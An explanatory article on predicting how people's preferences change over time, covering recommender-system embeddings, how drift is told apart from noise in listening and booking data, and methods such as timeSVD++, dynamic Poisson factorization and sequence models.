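# Can Machine Learning Predict How People's Preferences Will Change?

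## What does it mean to predict what someone will come to want?

A recommender system is software that selects which items to show each user, usually based on records of past behaviour. Music services, online shops and video platforms use these systems to estimate which songs, goods or films a person would like now. But tastes change, and an estimate that is right today may be wrong in two years. Predicting a person's later tastes is a separate problem, and economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all worked on it.

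A music service could try to predict four things about a listener who plays only pop today and will play only jazz in two years.

The service could estimate the listener's present taste. Her record contains only pop, so it would correctly infer that she likes pop. It would make the same correct inference about another listener with an identical record who will still be playing pop in ten years.

The service could track the change once her behaviour shows it. If she plays a jazz album some months from now, then three more, the service raises its estimate of how much she likes jazz. Koren (2010) developed a well-known method of this kind on Netflix film ratings in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*. The method was central to the winning entry in Netflix's public contest for better recommendations. Koren deliberately did not try to extrapolate a user's future changes, calling this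 "seemingly too difficult, especially given a limited amount of known data".

A predictive method could forecast that a listener will come to want jazz while her record still shows only pop. Since she has no jazz plays yet, the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from older listeners whose records once looked like hers. *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (McAuley and Leskovec, 2013) gives the example of the film *Seven Samurai*, which a fan of action films may not enjoy now but may well enjoy after seeing many more films. Methods that only track changes in taste do not make such predictions. *Where To Next?* (Sanna Passino, Maystre and colleagues, 2021) points out that these methods allow for a user's tastes having changed since last year but cannot be used to work out what they will be next year.

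The service could also try to predict what she would have come to like if it had shown her other music. This is a counterfactual prediction about the recommender policy, the rule a recommender uses to choose what to show, based on a user's history. Suppose the service has long steered pop listeners towards jazz as they get older. A model trained on its logs could correctly predict that she will come to like jazz and still be wrong about what she would come to like if the steering stopped. Her record can't show the difference, because it covers only what happened with the steering.

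### A recommender in its simplest form

*Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) describes a standard design for a recommender system. The system stores a list of numbers for each user and each item, all of the same length. Engineers call these lists embeddings because they place users and items in a common space, where closeness or alignment stands for liking. To score an item for a user, the system multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, an operation called the dot product. It then shows the user the items with the highest scores.

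In a simple example, each list has two numbers, the first for pop and the second for jazz. The listener's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), a chart single's is (0.8, 0.1) and a jazz album's is (0.1, 0.9).

- Score of the single: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73
- Score of the album: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The service recommends the single. In two years, an embedding of (0.1, 0.9) would fit her better, giving scores of 0.17 for the single and 0.82 for the album. Forecasting here means working out the later embedding from data that ends today. Real systems use longer lists (Koren mentions 20 to 200 numbers), and nobody decides beforehand what each number stands for. Only some turn out to match a quality that a person could name, such as comedy versus drama.

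Training produces the numbers. Most systems learn from implicit feedback, which means behaviour such as clicks, plays and purchases, used as evidence of preference in place of ratings or answers. In one common version, every pair of a user and an item that she played gets the target 1, and every other pair gets the target 0. An algorithm then adjusts all the embeddings to make this sum small:

Σ α(u, i) × (score(u, i) − target(u, i))²

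The sum runs over all users u and all items i. The weight α is usually smaller for pairs where the user hasn't played the song, because not playing a song is weaker evidence than playing it. Another term penalises extreme values to keep the embeddings from fitting noise in the data.

Both kinds of target, the 1s and the 0s, are imprecise measures of what a user wants. A 1 means only that the user interacted with the item, as *Dot Product is All You Need* (2024) notes, and she may have disliked it. The 0s matter more for forecasting. Rendle observes that the items a user has not selected include both those she does not want and those the system should recommend to her in future. Jazz that our listener has not yet played but will love in two years has the same 0 today as music she will never like.

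The formula also contains no date. The basic model treats a user's history as an unordered set, so changing the order of her plays doesn't change any score. McAuley and Leskovec make the same point about a closely related model that predicts ratings.

### Preferences and the choices that reveal them

A preference here means a person's disposition to choose or value some things over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the basic form of this comparison as "Agent A prefers X to Y". Researchers don't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from what people do or report.

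A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chose, given what was available and at what price. In the simplest formal version, X counts as at least as good as Y for someone if she picked X when Y was also available. So if the service never offered the listener jazz, two years of pop plays give no evidence about how she ranks pop against jazz.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices alone, without reference to the mind. Others hold that preferences are mental states that combine with beliefs to produce choices. A model that predicts a shopper's every purchase has fully predicted her preferences under the first view, but under the second it can still be wrong about what she prefers, since she may be buying the cheap brand only until she finds work. The definition above follows the second view, because the first makes it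 hard even to ask whether a price cut changed what someone wants or only what she bought.

Asking people what they want also has faults, because they may answer dishonestly and the wording of a question can sway them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that builders of recommender systems have widely abandoned users' own ratings because systems that include them predict behaviour less well. That is a good reason to drop ratings when the aim is to predict the next click, but a weaker one when the aim is to learn what people want.

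### Accurate about the next click, uninformed about change

The horizon of a prediction is how far ahead it reaches, which can range from the next click to several years. At short horizons, the crude assumption that a person's preferences won't change works well. This assumption is called the persistence baseline, and a forecast of change is useful only if it is more accurate than this baseline.

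Predicting over a short horizon can make a rule look better than it is. Suppose the listener plays 20 tracks a day for two years, 14,600 in all, and, for simplicity, switches from pop to jazz overnight. The rule "same genre as the last track" is more than 99.99 per cent accurate, but its one error is on the first jazz track, the only play at which her taste changed.

Grocery data show a similar pattern. *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check* (Li, Jullien and colleagues, 2021) compared published methods for predicting a shopper's next basket on three datasets. In many settings, a rule that refills the basket with the shopper's most frequent past purchases beat methods based on deep learning. Items the shopper had bought before made up 19, 41 and 60 per cent of the baskets to be predicted in the three datasets, and they were much easier to predict than new items. Most of the gains reported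 for recent methods came from favouring repeat items, even though several of those methods had components designed to find new ones. A first purchase does not necessarily reflect a new taste, since a different brand of yoghurt may satisfy an old one. But if models are poor at predicting new items of any sort, a good overall score gives little reason to trust their predictions of new tastes.

Test design adds to the problem. A common procedure hides each user's last recorded action and tests whether the model can predict it. *HORIZON* (Goel, Chitale and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the Amazon reviews of some 54 million users, instead trains models on data from before 2020 and tests them on earlier and later periods, and on familiar and unfamiliar users. Strong results under the usual conditions did not reliably carry over to the others. But when the benchmark tests familiar users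 on the years after the cut-off, it reveals their actual purchases one by one as the test proceeds. A model can therefore score well on late purchases by using the purchases just before them, without forecasting anything from 2020. The forecast horizon is the gap between the last action the model has seen and the one it predicts, regardless of the training data's age.

A model can also beat the persistence baseline without predicting any change in preferences. If the baseline copies one unusual month, a model that averages the last six months will often do better.

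### Where changes in preference come from

Consumption itself changes some preferences. Satiation is a fall in liking caused by repeated consumption, as when someone tires of a favourite mustard and comes to like another brand better. With an acquired taste, liking grows with repeated consumption. On the beer-rating site RateBeer, McAuley and Leskovec found that beginners gave higher ratings than experienced users to almost all lagers, while experienced users gave higher ratings to almost all strong, hoppy ales. Their model infers experience from the ratings themselves, so this is not an independent measure of expertise. These changes should be the easiest to predict from a service's own records, because the records include the consumption that causes them, such as the jars bought or the beers reviewed.

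Other changes usually have causes outside the record, such as new information or social influence. A person who learns that fluoride prevents cavities may come to prefer fluoride toothpaste, and may drop the preference if she stops believing it. A fifteen-year-old may come to like a band because her friends listen to it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a review of research on how preferences form and change, describe adolescence as a time of heightened sensitivity to peers.

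Life events can also change what people want. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six preferences before and after a new experience they had planned. After 17.5 per cent of the events that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This figure probably overstates how much events change people's preferences in general, because participants had picked six preferences they thought the event might affect. *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (Way, Gil and colleagues, 2019) analysed Spotify data on more than 16 million American listeners and found that moving to another state had only a small effect on musical taste.

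New products can change how people value older ones. McAuley and Leskovec imagine adults who enjoy the Harry Potter films for their special effects and lose interest once newer films make the effects look dated.

Ageing is different again, because a service that has a user's date of birth can calculate when she will turn thirty. In *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* (2019), pop's share of listening peaks at 13.5 per cent, among 13- and 14-year-olds. Jazz's share is lowest, at 2.2 per cent, among those aged 15 and 16, and tends to rise across the older groups. These figures compare people of different ages at one time, so they don't show that anyone moved from pop to jazz, as our listener did. The older groups may always have liked jazz more.

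Choices can also change while preferences stay the same. The listener might play jazz for an evening because she is tired, for a month because a jazz subscription is free, or for a year because a licensing dispute has removed most pop from the service. Someone else in the household might be using her account. A new product may simply add an option she would always have chosen. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that changes in prices and incomes could explain habits, addiction, fashions and the effects of marketing without any change in preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely stopped discussing preference change as a result, but the same entry expresses doubt that such explanations can cover every case.

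Researchers disagree about whether the effects of mood count as changes in preference. Kanwal and Tran count the effects of hunger and arousal. For predictions over months or years, the narrower usage, which excludes these effects, works better because hunger passes after a meal and what the person likes in general stays the same. A rough test for whether price or availability explains a change in choices is to restore the old conditions and see whether the old choices return. The test can mislead because someone who could listen only to jazz for a year may have come to like it.

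### What the evidence has to settle

To find out from data whether changes in preference have regularities, Sanna Passino and colleagues ask how well a preference for one thing now predicts a preference for another thing in the next period. Some models of preference drift, the change over time in a person's measured preferences, are based on the assumption that it does not. They treat taste as a random walk, in which each step is as likely to go one way as another, so the expected taste tomorrow is the taste today. If that assumption were true, no forecast could do better than the persistence baseline.

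The available data may not be enough to identify any regularities in how preferences change. Services record what people chose from the options they were shown. Franklin and colleagues also cite a formal proof that we cannot infer both how rational a person is and what she prefers from her behaviour alone, without further assumptions about what people value.

Acting on a forecast of someone's preferences can make the forecast invalid. A service that predicts our listener will come to like jazz has a reason to start playing her jazz now. Preference and behaviour influence each other, as Franklin and colleagues stress, so hearing jazz early may lead her to like it sooner, or create a liking that would never have arisen. It may also bore her because she isn't ready for it yet. The model learned from listeners who found jazz in their own time, so its forecast may not apply to her once the service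 intervenes.

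## How much do people's tastes change, and how is change told from noise?

To check a forecast of someone's tastes, researchers first need to measure how far her tastes moved. With listening records they usually work out how her plays divide among genres in one period, do the same for a later period, and compare the two sets of shares. A common measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

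distance = ½ × Σ |share of genre g in period 1 − share of genre g in period 2|

Suppose a listener's plays are 80 per cent pop, 15 per cent rock and 5 per cent jazz in one quarter, and 50, 15 and 35 per cent in another. The differences are 0.30, 0 and 0.30, and the distance is half their sum, 0.30, meaning that 30 per cent of her listening moved from one genre to another. The sum is halved because it counts the change twice, once as a decrease in pop and once as an increase in jazz. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and a distance of 1 means the two periods have no genre in common.

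Sanna Passino and colleagues used this measure on 10,000 British Spotify users before fitting a model to predict how tastes would change. Their data cover 18 quarters, from the start of 2016 to the middle of 2020, and sort tracks into 4,430 genres. The average distance between a user's genre shares in the first quarter and in each later quarter grew over time. Between the last two quarters alone, the average distance was 0.389. The same comparison gave 0.301 for a small sample of users of the music site Last.fm. From 2018 to 2019, the average distance was 0.618 for film ratings on MovieLens and 0.584 for restaurant reviews on Yelp.

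A large distance can appear even when a person's taste hasn't changed, so 0.389 doesn't necessarily mean that people replace almost two-fifths of their genre mix in three months.

### How far an unchanged taste appears to move

A hypothetical listener likes ten genres equally and always will. She plays 100 tracks a quarter, picking each one independently. Her count for each genre averages ten, with a standard deviation of 3. The difference between two quarters' counts for a genre has a standard deviation of about 4.2 and an average absolute size of about 3.4 tracks, or 3.4 per cent of her plays. Adding this up over ten genres and halving the total gives an expected distance of about 0.17 between the two quarters, even though her tastes have not changed.

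The size of this noise depends on how much she plays, how finely the service divides music into genres, and whether she picks tracks one at a time:

| Tracks per quarter | Genres, equally liked | How she picks | Expected distance with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | one at a time | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 10 | one at a time | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | one at a time | 0.52 |
| 100 | 10 | albums of ten tracks, each in one genre | 0.50 |

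Albums make such a difference because 100 tracks played as whole albums amount to only ten choices. Real listening does come in clumps. In *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify*, Mok, Way and colleagues (2022) followed 100,000 American subscribers for four years and measured how much the share of first-time plays varied from week to week. They then shuffled the tracks within each user's history and measured again. The share was steadier in the real history than in the shuffled one for only 12 per cent of users, and weeks with many first-time plays tended to follow one another.

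A researcher can correct for noise by comparing each measured distance with the distance expected for a listener with the same number of plays whose tastes had not changed. To estimate that distance, the researcher can pool the listener's plays from both quarters, randomly split them into two groups of the original sizes, compute the distance between the groups, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. Because plays come in clusters, it is safer to shuffle whole albums or listening sessions than single tracks.

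Subtracting the noise from the measured distance can understate the real change. Suppose five of the listener's ten genres rise from 10 to 14 per cent of her taste and the other five fall to 6 per cent, a true distance of 0.20. With 100 independent picks a quarter, the measured distance will average about 0.24. Subtracting the 0.17 expected from chance alone leaves 0.07, about a third of the real change. The noise doesn't add in full to the real change because chance widens the gap in some genres and narrows it in others.

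The Spotify subscribers that Mok and colleagues studied played about 30 tracks a day, or 2,700 a quarter. If someone with a fixed taste spread that many plays evenly over 200 genres, the expected distance would be about 0.15 with tracks picked independently and 0.46 with albums of ten tracks. The measured distance, 0.389, lies between the two. Real listeners favour a few genres, which lowers the noise, but sorting tracks into 4,430 genres rather than 200 raises it. So the measured distance could reflect a lot of real change or rather little.

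The growth in distance over time is better evidence of change. If tastes are fixed and the number of plays stays about the same, the expected distance between two quarters is the same whether they are three months or four years apart. If the distance keeps growing as the gap gets longer, something lasting has changed in what people play.

Survey researchers use similar reasoning. If people's views change lastingly, their third answer to a question should resemble their second more than their first. If their views are settled and their answers merely waver between interviews, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compared these two models on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a large American survey. The results were mixed but fitted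 settled views somewhat better. By contrast, *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from much longer panels that people do change after major life transitions. Both findings may be right, since a panel lasting a few years catches few such transitions.

Survey answers are noisy too. According to *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, standard scales for emotion and personality typically have a reliability of only 0.5 to 0.6. At a reliability of 0.6, two surveys of the same people would correlate at about 0.6 even if nobody had changed, so a correlation of that size between last year's answers and this year's is not evidence of change.

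### Who stays in the data

The Spotify analysis kept only users who were active in every quarter, so changes in its averages can't come from users joining or leaving. But this leaves out everyone who quit or took a long break, whose tastes may have changed more or less than most. Mok and colleagues, who also required continuous activity, compared their users with a representative sample of paying subscribers. Both groups listened to 24 genres on average, and daily plays were similar, at 30 and 27. This suggests that the long-term users listen about as broadly as other subscribers, but it doesn't show that their tastes change at a typical rate.

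When people enter or leave the data, an average can move in the opposite direction to individual people's behaviour. *Before They Were Cool* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 78 occasions on which an artist on Last.fm suddenly gained many new listeners without a new release. Afterwards, plays per listener fell by 9 per cent relative to similar artists, even though early fans were less likely to leave. Over the next six months, 25.8 per cent of early fans stopped playing the artist, compared with 29.1 per cent of the comparison artists' fans. Early fans who had already stopped listening were also more likely to come back. Because listening to any release normally fades with time, the researchers matched artists at the same point in their release cycle. Without that step, the normal decline would have looked like large numbers of fans leaving.

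A comparison group can also show how much people's tastes fluctuate when nothing has happened to them. Way and colleagues found that moving to another state had a small effect on taste. They paired 592,716 movers with people of the same gender and age group who stayed behind. In the months after the move, most movers' tastes differed from those of their matched stayers by no more than one standard deviation of ordinary month-to-month fluctuation. Among people who had apparently moved longer ago, 57.5 per cent had tastes closer to those of their new state than the comparison with stayers would predict. If moving had no effect, that figure would be about 50 per cent. The study's distance measure also accounted for similarity between genres, unlike total variation distance, which counts a switch from bebop to hard bop, a neighbouring style of jazz, as much as a switch from bebop to death metal.

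### Two years of Airbnb searches

In October 2026, Dabriwal, Wang and colleagues at the accommodation site Airbnb reported larger changes. Their paper, *SIFT*, compared each guest's use of search filters, such as those for a pool or wifi, in two separate twelve-month periods. For 60 to 65 per cent of guests, the most-used filter was different in the second period. On average, 2.65 of a guest's five most-used filters were the same in both periods, and 44 per cent of guests kept two or fewer.

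The two periods had to cover the same seasons because people want different things from a summer trip and a winter one. If the researchers compared one half-year with the next, a guest who swims every July and skis every January would seem to change her preferences twice a year. The periods also could not overlap. If a researcher compares a guest's last year with her last two years, the last year is in both records, which makes her look more consistent than she is.

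Chance could still explain part of the result. Suppose a guest applies one filter a year, and each year she has a 50 per cent chance of picking the pool, a 30 per cent chance of picking wifi and a 20 per cent chance of picking parking. Her top filter will differ between two years 62 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5² − 0.3² − 0.2²), even though her preferences haven't changed. The effect would be smaller for guests who search more often. Dabriwal and colleagues checked that the findings held without automated traffic, and for filters whose overall use was stable, but they don't report how often a guest's top filter would differ if her preferences stayed the same.

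Some individual cases are hard to attribute to chance. One guest never used the crib filter in the first year, then used it more than any other filter in the second. Other guests began asking for more bedrooms, which could reflect a growing family or a single trip with the grandparents.

The researchers also measured how often searches with a given filter ended in a booking. Between the two years, this rate changed on average by 24.2 per cent with filters weighted by use and by 35.5 per cent with all filters counted equally. For the least stable filter, it changed by 88.3 per cent. These are relative changes, so a rise of 24.2 per cent would take a rate of 10 per cent to about 12.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that guests' preferences change far faster than the usefulness of the filters. The comparison somewhat favours this conclusion, because a rate averaged over many people is steadier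 than one person's handful of searches.

### Other false signs of drift

Besides licensing disputes, other changes in a catalogue can look like changes in taste. Koren observes in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* that products gain and lose popularity as new ones arrive, while customers' own tastes also evolve. Even a fixed catalogue gets older, and Communications of the ACM reported that a typical film on Netflix received more favourable ratings as its DVD aged. One likely reason is that people who seek out an old film expect to enjoy it.

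Changes to a service's interface can look like changes in taste. In early 2004 the average rating on Netflix jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. A change in the service is a more likely cause than all customers starting to enjoy films more at the same moment. A music service could also increase jazz listening overnight by moving its jazz playlists to the home screen. Comparing a user's change with the change among all users over the same dates helps separate such effects from changes in her own taste.

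Shared accounts are harder to detect. If a woman plays only pop, but her son's film soundtracks make up 30 per cent of her account's plays during the school holidays, the account moves by 0.30 and then back. Mok and colleagues found that children's music made up 1.0 per cent of the tracks newly discovered by users aged 35 to 44, at least twice the figure for any other age group. This is probably because these users have children, and nobody can tell from the account who wanted the music. The study also found a strong seasonal pattern, with Christmas music making up 6.6 per cent of the oldest group's discoveries in December and less than 0.2 per cent in January.

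Users can also change how they use a rating scale. Someone who once gave jazz five stars and pop three, and now gives them four and two, rates more harshly but still prefers jazz by the same margin. Zafari, Moser and Baarslag (2019), in *Modelling and analysis of temporal preference drifts*, built a model that separates such shifts in rating behaviour from changes in what a user likes, such as a new preference for drama over comedy. How each component changed over time depended heavily on the dataset, so a correction that works for films may not work for restaurants. The simplest correction is to subtract each user's average rating in each period, but this would also hide a real loss of interest in everything.

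Some current measures of drift combine several of these problems. *MEMOIR* (2026), a recommender design tested on Amazon reviews, gives each customer a drift score based on how much the mix of product categories differs from one period to the next, how much her average rating varies, and what fraction of the items are new to her record. A customer whose tastes haven't changed could score highly on the first part because she reviewed only a few things, on the second because she rated more harshly for a while, and on the third because she has no reason to buy a second kettle. The method then labels the top quarter of customers "high drift", which it would do even if nobody's tastes had changed.

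### Differences between ages and between people

The longest listening records suggest that tastes keep changing through adult life. *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) used 15 years of Last.fm data and found that younger users listen broadly to contemporary popular music, while older users have more personal habits. According to the University of Gothenburg's summary, *We get less favourite songs as we age*, the study covers more than 40,000 users and 542 million plays and found that listening becomes more varied between adolescence and adulthood, then narrows. Older listeners still play new music but return repeatedly to the songs of their youth. But no user's record is longer than 15 years, so differences between generations may again explain part of the pattern.

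Part of a person's taste seems to last for decades. Way and colleagues found that listeners especially like music released when they were between 10 and 20. The University of Jyväskylä's *Global study shows why the songs from our teens leave a lasting* (2025) reports that the music with the strongest emotional hold on people tends to date from when they were around 17.

Whether older people are more set in their ways depends on what researchers measure. In the Spotify data of Mok and colleagues, users aged 55 to 64 varied their tracks more than users aged 18 to 24, who repeated their favourites more. Distinct tracks made up 26 per cent of plays in the older group and 16 per cent in the younger. But the older users' tracks were more alike and covered a narrower range of styles.

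Chance alone also makes many genres appear in or vanish from a person's listening. If a genre makes up a steady 1 per cent of someone's taste and she plays 100 tracks a quarter, she will play none of it in 37 per cent of quarters, and it will appear or disappear between consecutive quarters 46 per cent of the time. *Modeling Musical Genre Trajectories through Pathlet Learning* (Marey, Laclau and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,000 users of the streaming service Deezer over 17 months and found that a significant share of the change from one period to the next came from genres appearing or disappearing. Its model of how genres appear includes only those the user had played in some earlier period, so it covers returns to a genre but not first encounters.

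Researchers need a long enough record of a user's past listening to identify first encounters, since everything looks new on the user's first day. *Familiarizing with Music* (Moscati, Afchar and colleagues, 2025) used each Deezer user's first six months to establish what they already knew, and counted discoveries only after that. Users who said they were more intrigued by unfamiliar styles discovered more music. People tended to enter a new area of music through popular tracks that were not very typical of it, then moved on to less popular and more typical ones.

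Other differences between people don't appear in listening records. *I Can See Clearly Now* (2026) surveyed 900 young people in the Netherlands six times, from an average age of about 12 into young adulthood. Those with a less clear sense of self liked heavy metal and goth music more, and this link persisted into young adulthood. Clarity about oneself had no consistent link with liking pop, hip-hop and dance music in mid- to late adolescence, but by young adulthood a clearer sense of self mostly went with liking them more.

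## How do recommender systems keep up with a taste that is moving?

The simplest way to track a changing taste is with a running average. Each night, a music service could estimate jazz's share of a listener's taste as 90 per cent of the previous night's estimate plus 10 per cent of that day's jazz share. If she switches from all pop to all jazz, the estimate passes one half after seven days and 90 per cent after 22. If she plays jazz for only one day, for a party, the estimate rises to 10 per cent and then fades. If the service gives each new day a weight of 50 per cent instead, the estimate reaches one half after one day of jazz, even if that day was the party. A running average can respond faster only by reacting more to passing events.

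### A slow trend and a daily mood

*Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) presents timeSVD++, which handles lasting and passing changes with separate terms. The method predicts how many stars a user will give a film. It starts from the average of all ratings, then adds a bias for the film and a bias for the user, the amounts by which their ratings usually differ from that average. If the average is 3.7 stars, and *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more and Joe usually gives 0.3 less, the starting estimate for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. The dot product of Joe's and the film's embeddings then adjusts this estimate for his particular tastes.

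In timeSVD++, most of these quantities depend on the date t:

predicted rating(t) = average + film bias(t) + user bias(t) + film embedding · user embedding(t)

The full version has another term for which films the user has rated, whatever the stars. The film's embedding stays fixed because a film doesn't change. The user's bias has three parts:

user bias(t) = b + α × dev(t) + b_day(t)

Here b is the lasting part, α × dev(t) is a slow trend, and b_day(t) is a separate number for each day on which the user rated something. Every entry in the user's embedding has the same three parts. The function dev(t) is the number of days between t and the user's average rating date, raised to the power 0.4, with a minus sign if t is before that date. The power flattens the trend over time, so dev(t) is 6.3 at 100 days and only 11.0 at 400 days.

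Koren tested the method on more than 100 million Netflix ratings, using the root mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily. With 200 numbers per embedding, timeSVD++ had an error of 0.8799, compared with 0.8911 for the same model without dates. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9514, and the entry that won the contest after almost three years of work had 0.8554. With ten numbers per embedding, timeSVD++ (0.8971) was more accurate than plain matrix factorisation, the basic embedding model, with 200 (0.9009).

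The day-specific terms matter a great deal, even though the model sets them to zero for future days because it has no ratings from those days to fit them. Koren also tested the biases alone, without embeddings. Letting the films' biases change reduced the error from 0.9799 to 0.9771, adding the users' slow trends reduced it to 0.9731, and adding the day-specific terms reduced it to 0.9605. The 2010 version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* explains that these terms help by accounting for temporary effects in past ratings. If a user gave unusually high ratings one evening because she was in a good mood, the term for that day absorbs the excess, which leaves a better estimate of her lasting taste.

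The trend term does have a value on future dates. If a user's embedding has been moving towards crime dramas, the formula moves it a little further. But someone who has never watched a crime drama has no such trend, and the penalty on extreme values keeps α near zero unless the data support a larger value. The trend term can therefore only extend changes that have already begun.

Koren also tried giving old ratings less weight, much as the running average does. Predictions improved as the discount got weaker and were best with no discount, even though users' tastes changed. Many old preferences persist, and old ratings also help the model learn which films are related. If someone rated two films highly in the same week, that is evidence the films are related, even if it happened years ago.

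### A taste that wanders without direction

Charlin, Ranganath and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Poisson Factorization*, modelled clicks and other implicit feedback instead of ratings. They divided time into periods of three or six months and gave each user a strength for each of 20 interests. Each strength has a fixed part and a part u that changes from one period to the next:

u(t) = u(t − 1) + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance σ²

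Items change in the same way, since an old paper can attract new readers. To compute the expected number of clicks by a user on an item, the model multiplies exp(user's strength) by exp(item's strength) for each of the 20 interests and adds the results. Fitted to ten years of clicks on arXiv, a website for scientific papers, the model showed one reader's interests moving from graph theory and quantum cryptography to data structures and then to compressed sensing. A model that ignored the dates of the clicks would have kept recommending graph theory years after the reader had lost interest in it.

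In this model u follows a random walk, so the model cannot forecast which direction u will move. After h periods, u(t + h) equals u(t) plus h independent noise terms with mean zero. Its expected value is therefore still u(t), but its variance has grown by hσ², so predictions further ahead are less certain.

Because of the exponential, a step up adds more clicks than an equal step down removes, so expected clicks grow with the horizon, but by the same factor, exp(hσ²/2), for every interest. If a listener's strengths are 2 for pop and 0 for jazz, their exponentials are 7.4 and 1.0. With a variance of 0.1 per period, the expected values four periods later are 9.0 and 1.2, so pop is still 7.4 times as strong as jazz. The items' own random walks multiply everything by another common factor, so the ranking of recommendations for two years from now is the same as today's.

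The model still predicted later clicks better than models without dates. Charlin and colleagues trained on everything before a given period, tested on that period, and measured how many of the items each user went on to choose were among the 50 top recommendations:

| Data | Random walk | No dates, all past data | No dates, latest period only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 7,500 long-term users | 0.170 | 0.145 | 0.065 |
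| Netflix, 225,000 users | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.138 |
| arXiv, 5,000 users | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.023 |

Discarding old data hurt accuracy in two cases and improved it in the third. The random walk model did best in all three because it estimates how much weight to give old behaviour. It predicted from each user's most recent estimated taste, so the gain came from estimating current taste more accurately.

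This kind of tracking needs plenty of data on each person. Charlin and colleagues point out that with sparse data, you can't tell a few changing interests from many steady ones. Someone who plays rock in January, jazz in March and folk in May may have changed her taste twice, or may have liked all three throughout.

The model assumes that taste moves in no particular direction, and the data may contradict this. Sanna Passino and colleagues' Preference Transition Model instead learns from data the rates at which a liking for one genre leads to a liking for another.

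### Learning from the order of events

Recent recommenders are mostly sequence models, which take a user's actions in order and predict the next one. A recurrent neural network reads the actions one at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates after each action. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can compare any action directly with any earlier one and learn how much weight to give each earlier one. *Next Item Recommendation with Self-Attention* (2018) argued for such comparisons because a running summary can miss the relation between two particular items.

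Both designs usually have the same training objective, which *FINEST* (2024) writes out in full. For every user and every position in her history, the model assigns a probability to each item that could come next. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the items that did come next:

loss = − Σ log P(item t + 1, given items 1 to t)

Unlike a random walk, a sequence model can learn the direction in which tastes tend to change. If many listeners have gone from pop to soul and from soul to jazz, the model can raise the probability of jazz for a listener who has just started on soul, before she has played any jazz. This is a true forecast, though only of the next play.

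Learning about tastes further in the future reduces the loss very little. Suppose that listeners who play film scores are far more likely than others to love jazz in two years, but that the chance of their next track being jazz is 1.1 per cent instead of 1.0. Learning this would reduce the average loss on their plays by about 0.00005. If the model learns that people halfway through an album tend to play its next track, and raises that track's probability from 10 per cent to 50, the loss falls by 1.6 whenever they do. That reduction is about 30,000 times as large, although the first pattern is more useful for predicting what the listener will come to want.

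As early as 2016, *Collaborative Filtering with Recurrent Neural Networks* distinguished predicting what a user will consume next from predicting what she will consume eventually, and noted that models are usually trained to predict what comes next. *Not Only NTP* (2026) gives the example of a person who looks at a beauty salon, then a group purchase, then a hotel booking. At the salon, the model's only target is the group purchase, so it misses the shift towards travel two steps later. A single next item is also a noisy target, since it may be a gift, an impulse buy or a misclick.

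The pilot experiment in *From Past To Path* (2025) suggests that models trained only to predict the next item rely too much on recent behaviour. It tested how well models could predict from users' older actions when the most recent ones were withheld. A model also trained to fill in missing parts of the history did up to 43.95 per cent better than one with only next-item training.

One way to keep up with changing taste is to train a model on several upcoming items rather than just the next one. *Looking Farther with Confidence* (2026) adds the later items as extra targets during training, but the finished model still predicts only the next item. *Climber-Pilot* (2026) predicts several future items but warns that the order of the data can be misleading. Services often send recommendations in batches and log the user's responses one after another, so a model can treat the order of the log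 as a change in the user's interests. Even without that problem, the next few items may cover only minutes, and for someone who plays 20 tracks a day, the next ten cover about half a day.

*Beyond Learning from Next Item* (2022) trains its model on a different target, what each user consumes in the most recent part of the training period, to estimate which of their interests will last. This helps when someone's interest in a hobby is fading, but the method starts from interests they already have.

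### Finding the points of change

Long histories are a practical problem for sequence models because old interests can crowd out current ones. In *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave HSTU, a recent sequence model, each user's last 1,000 actions instead of the last 50. On KuaiRec, a short-video dataset, HSTU's accuracy score barely rose, from 0.0676 to 0.0689. On shopping data from Taobao, the score stayed at 0.1338, while training took almost seven times as long.

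The DRIFT method splits a user's history into stretches with a consistent taste. At each action, it measures how much the item differs from the one before, how much time has passed, and how much the mix of categories just before that point differs from the mix just after. A small neural network uses these measurements to score, from 0 to 1, how likely a new stretch is to begin there. The boundaries are soft, so an item near one can belong partly to both stretches. DRIFT then summarises each stretch and combines the summaries with the user's latest actions to predict the next item.

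Adding DRIFT to HSTU raised the share of correct items among the top 20 recommendations on KuaiRec from 0.154 to 0.187, a gain of 21.6 per cent. Adding it to another model, TIGER, cut training time on the same data by 97.4 per cent. Some of the benefit comes from compressing the history, since dividing it into equal segments also beat a method that searches the history for relevant items. The learned boundaries did better than equal segments, which is some evidence that they fall in useful places. But Li and colleagues tested them by next-item accuracy and had no independent record of when anyone's taste changed.

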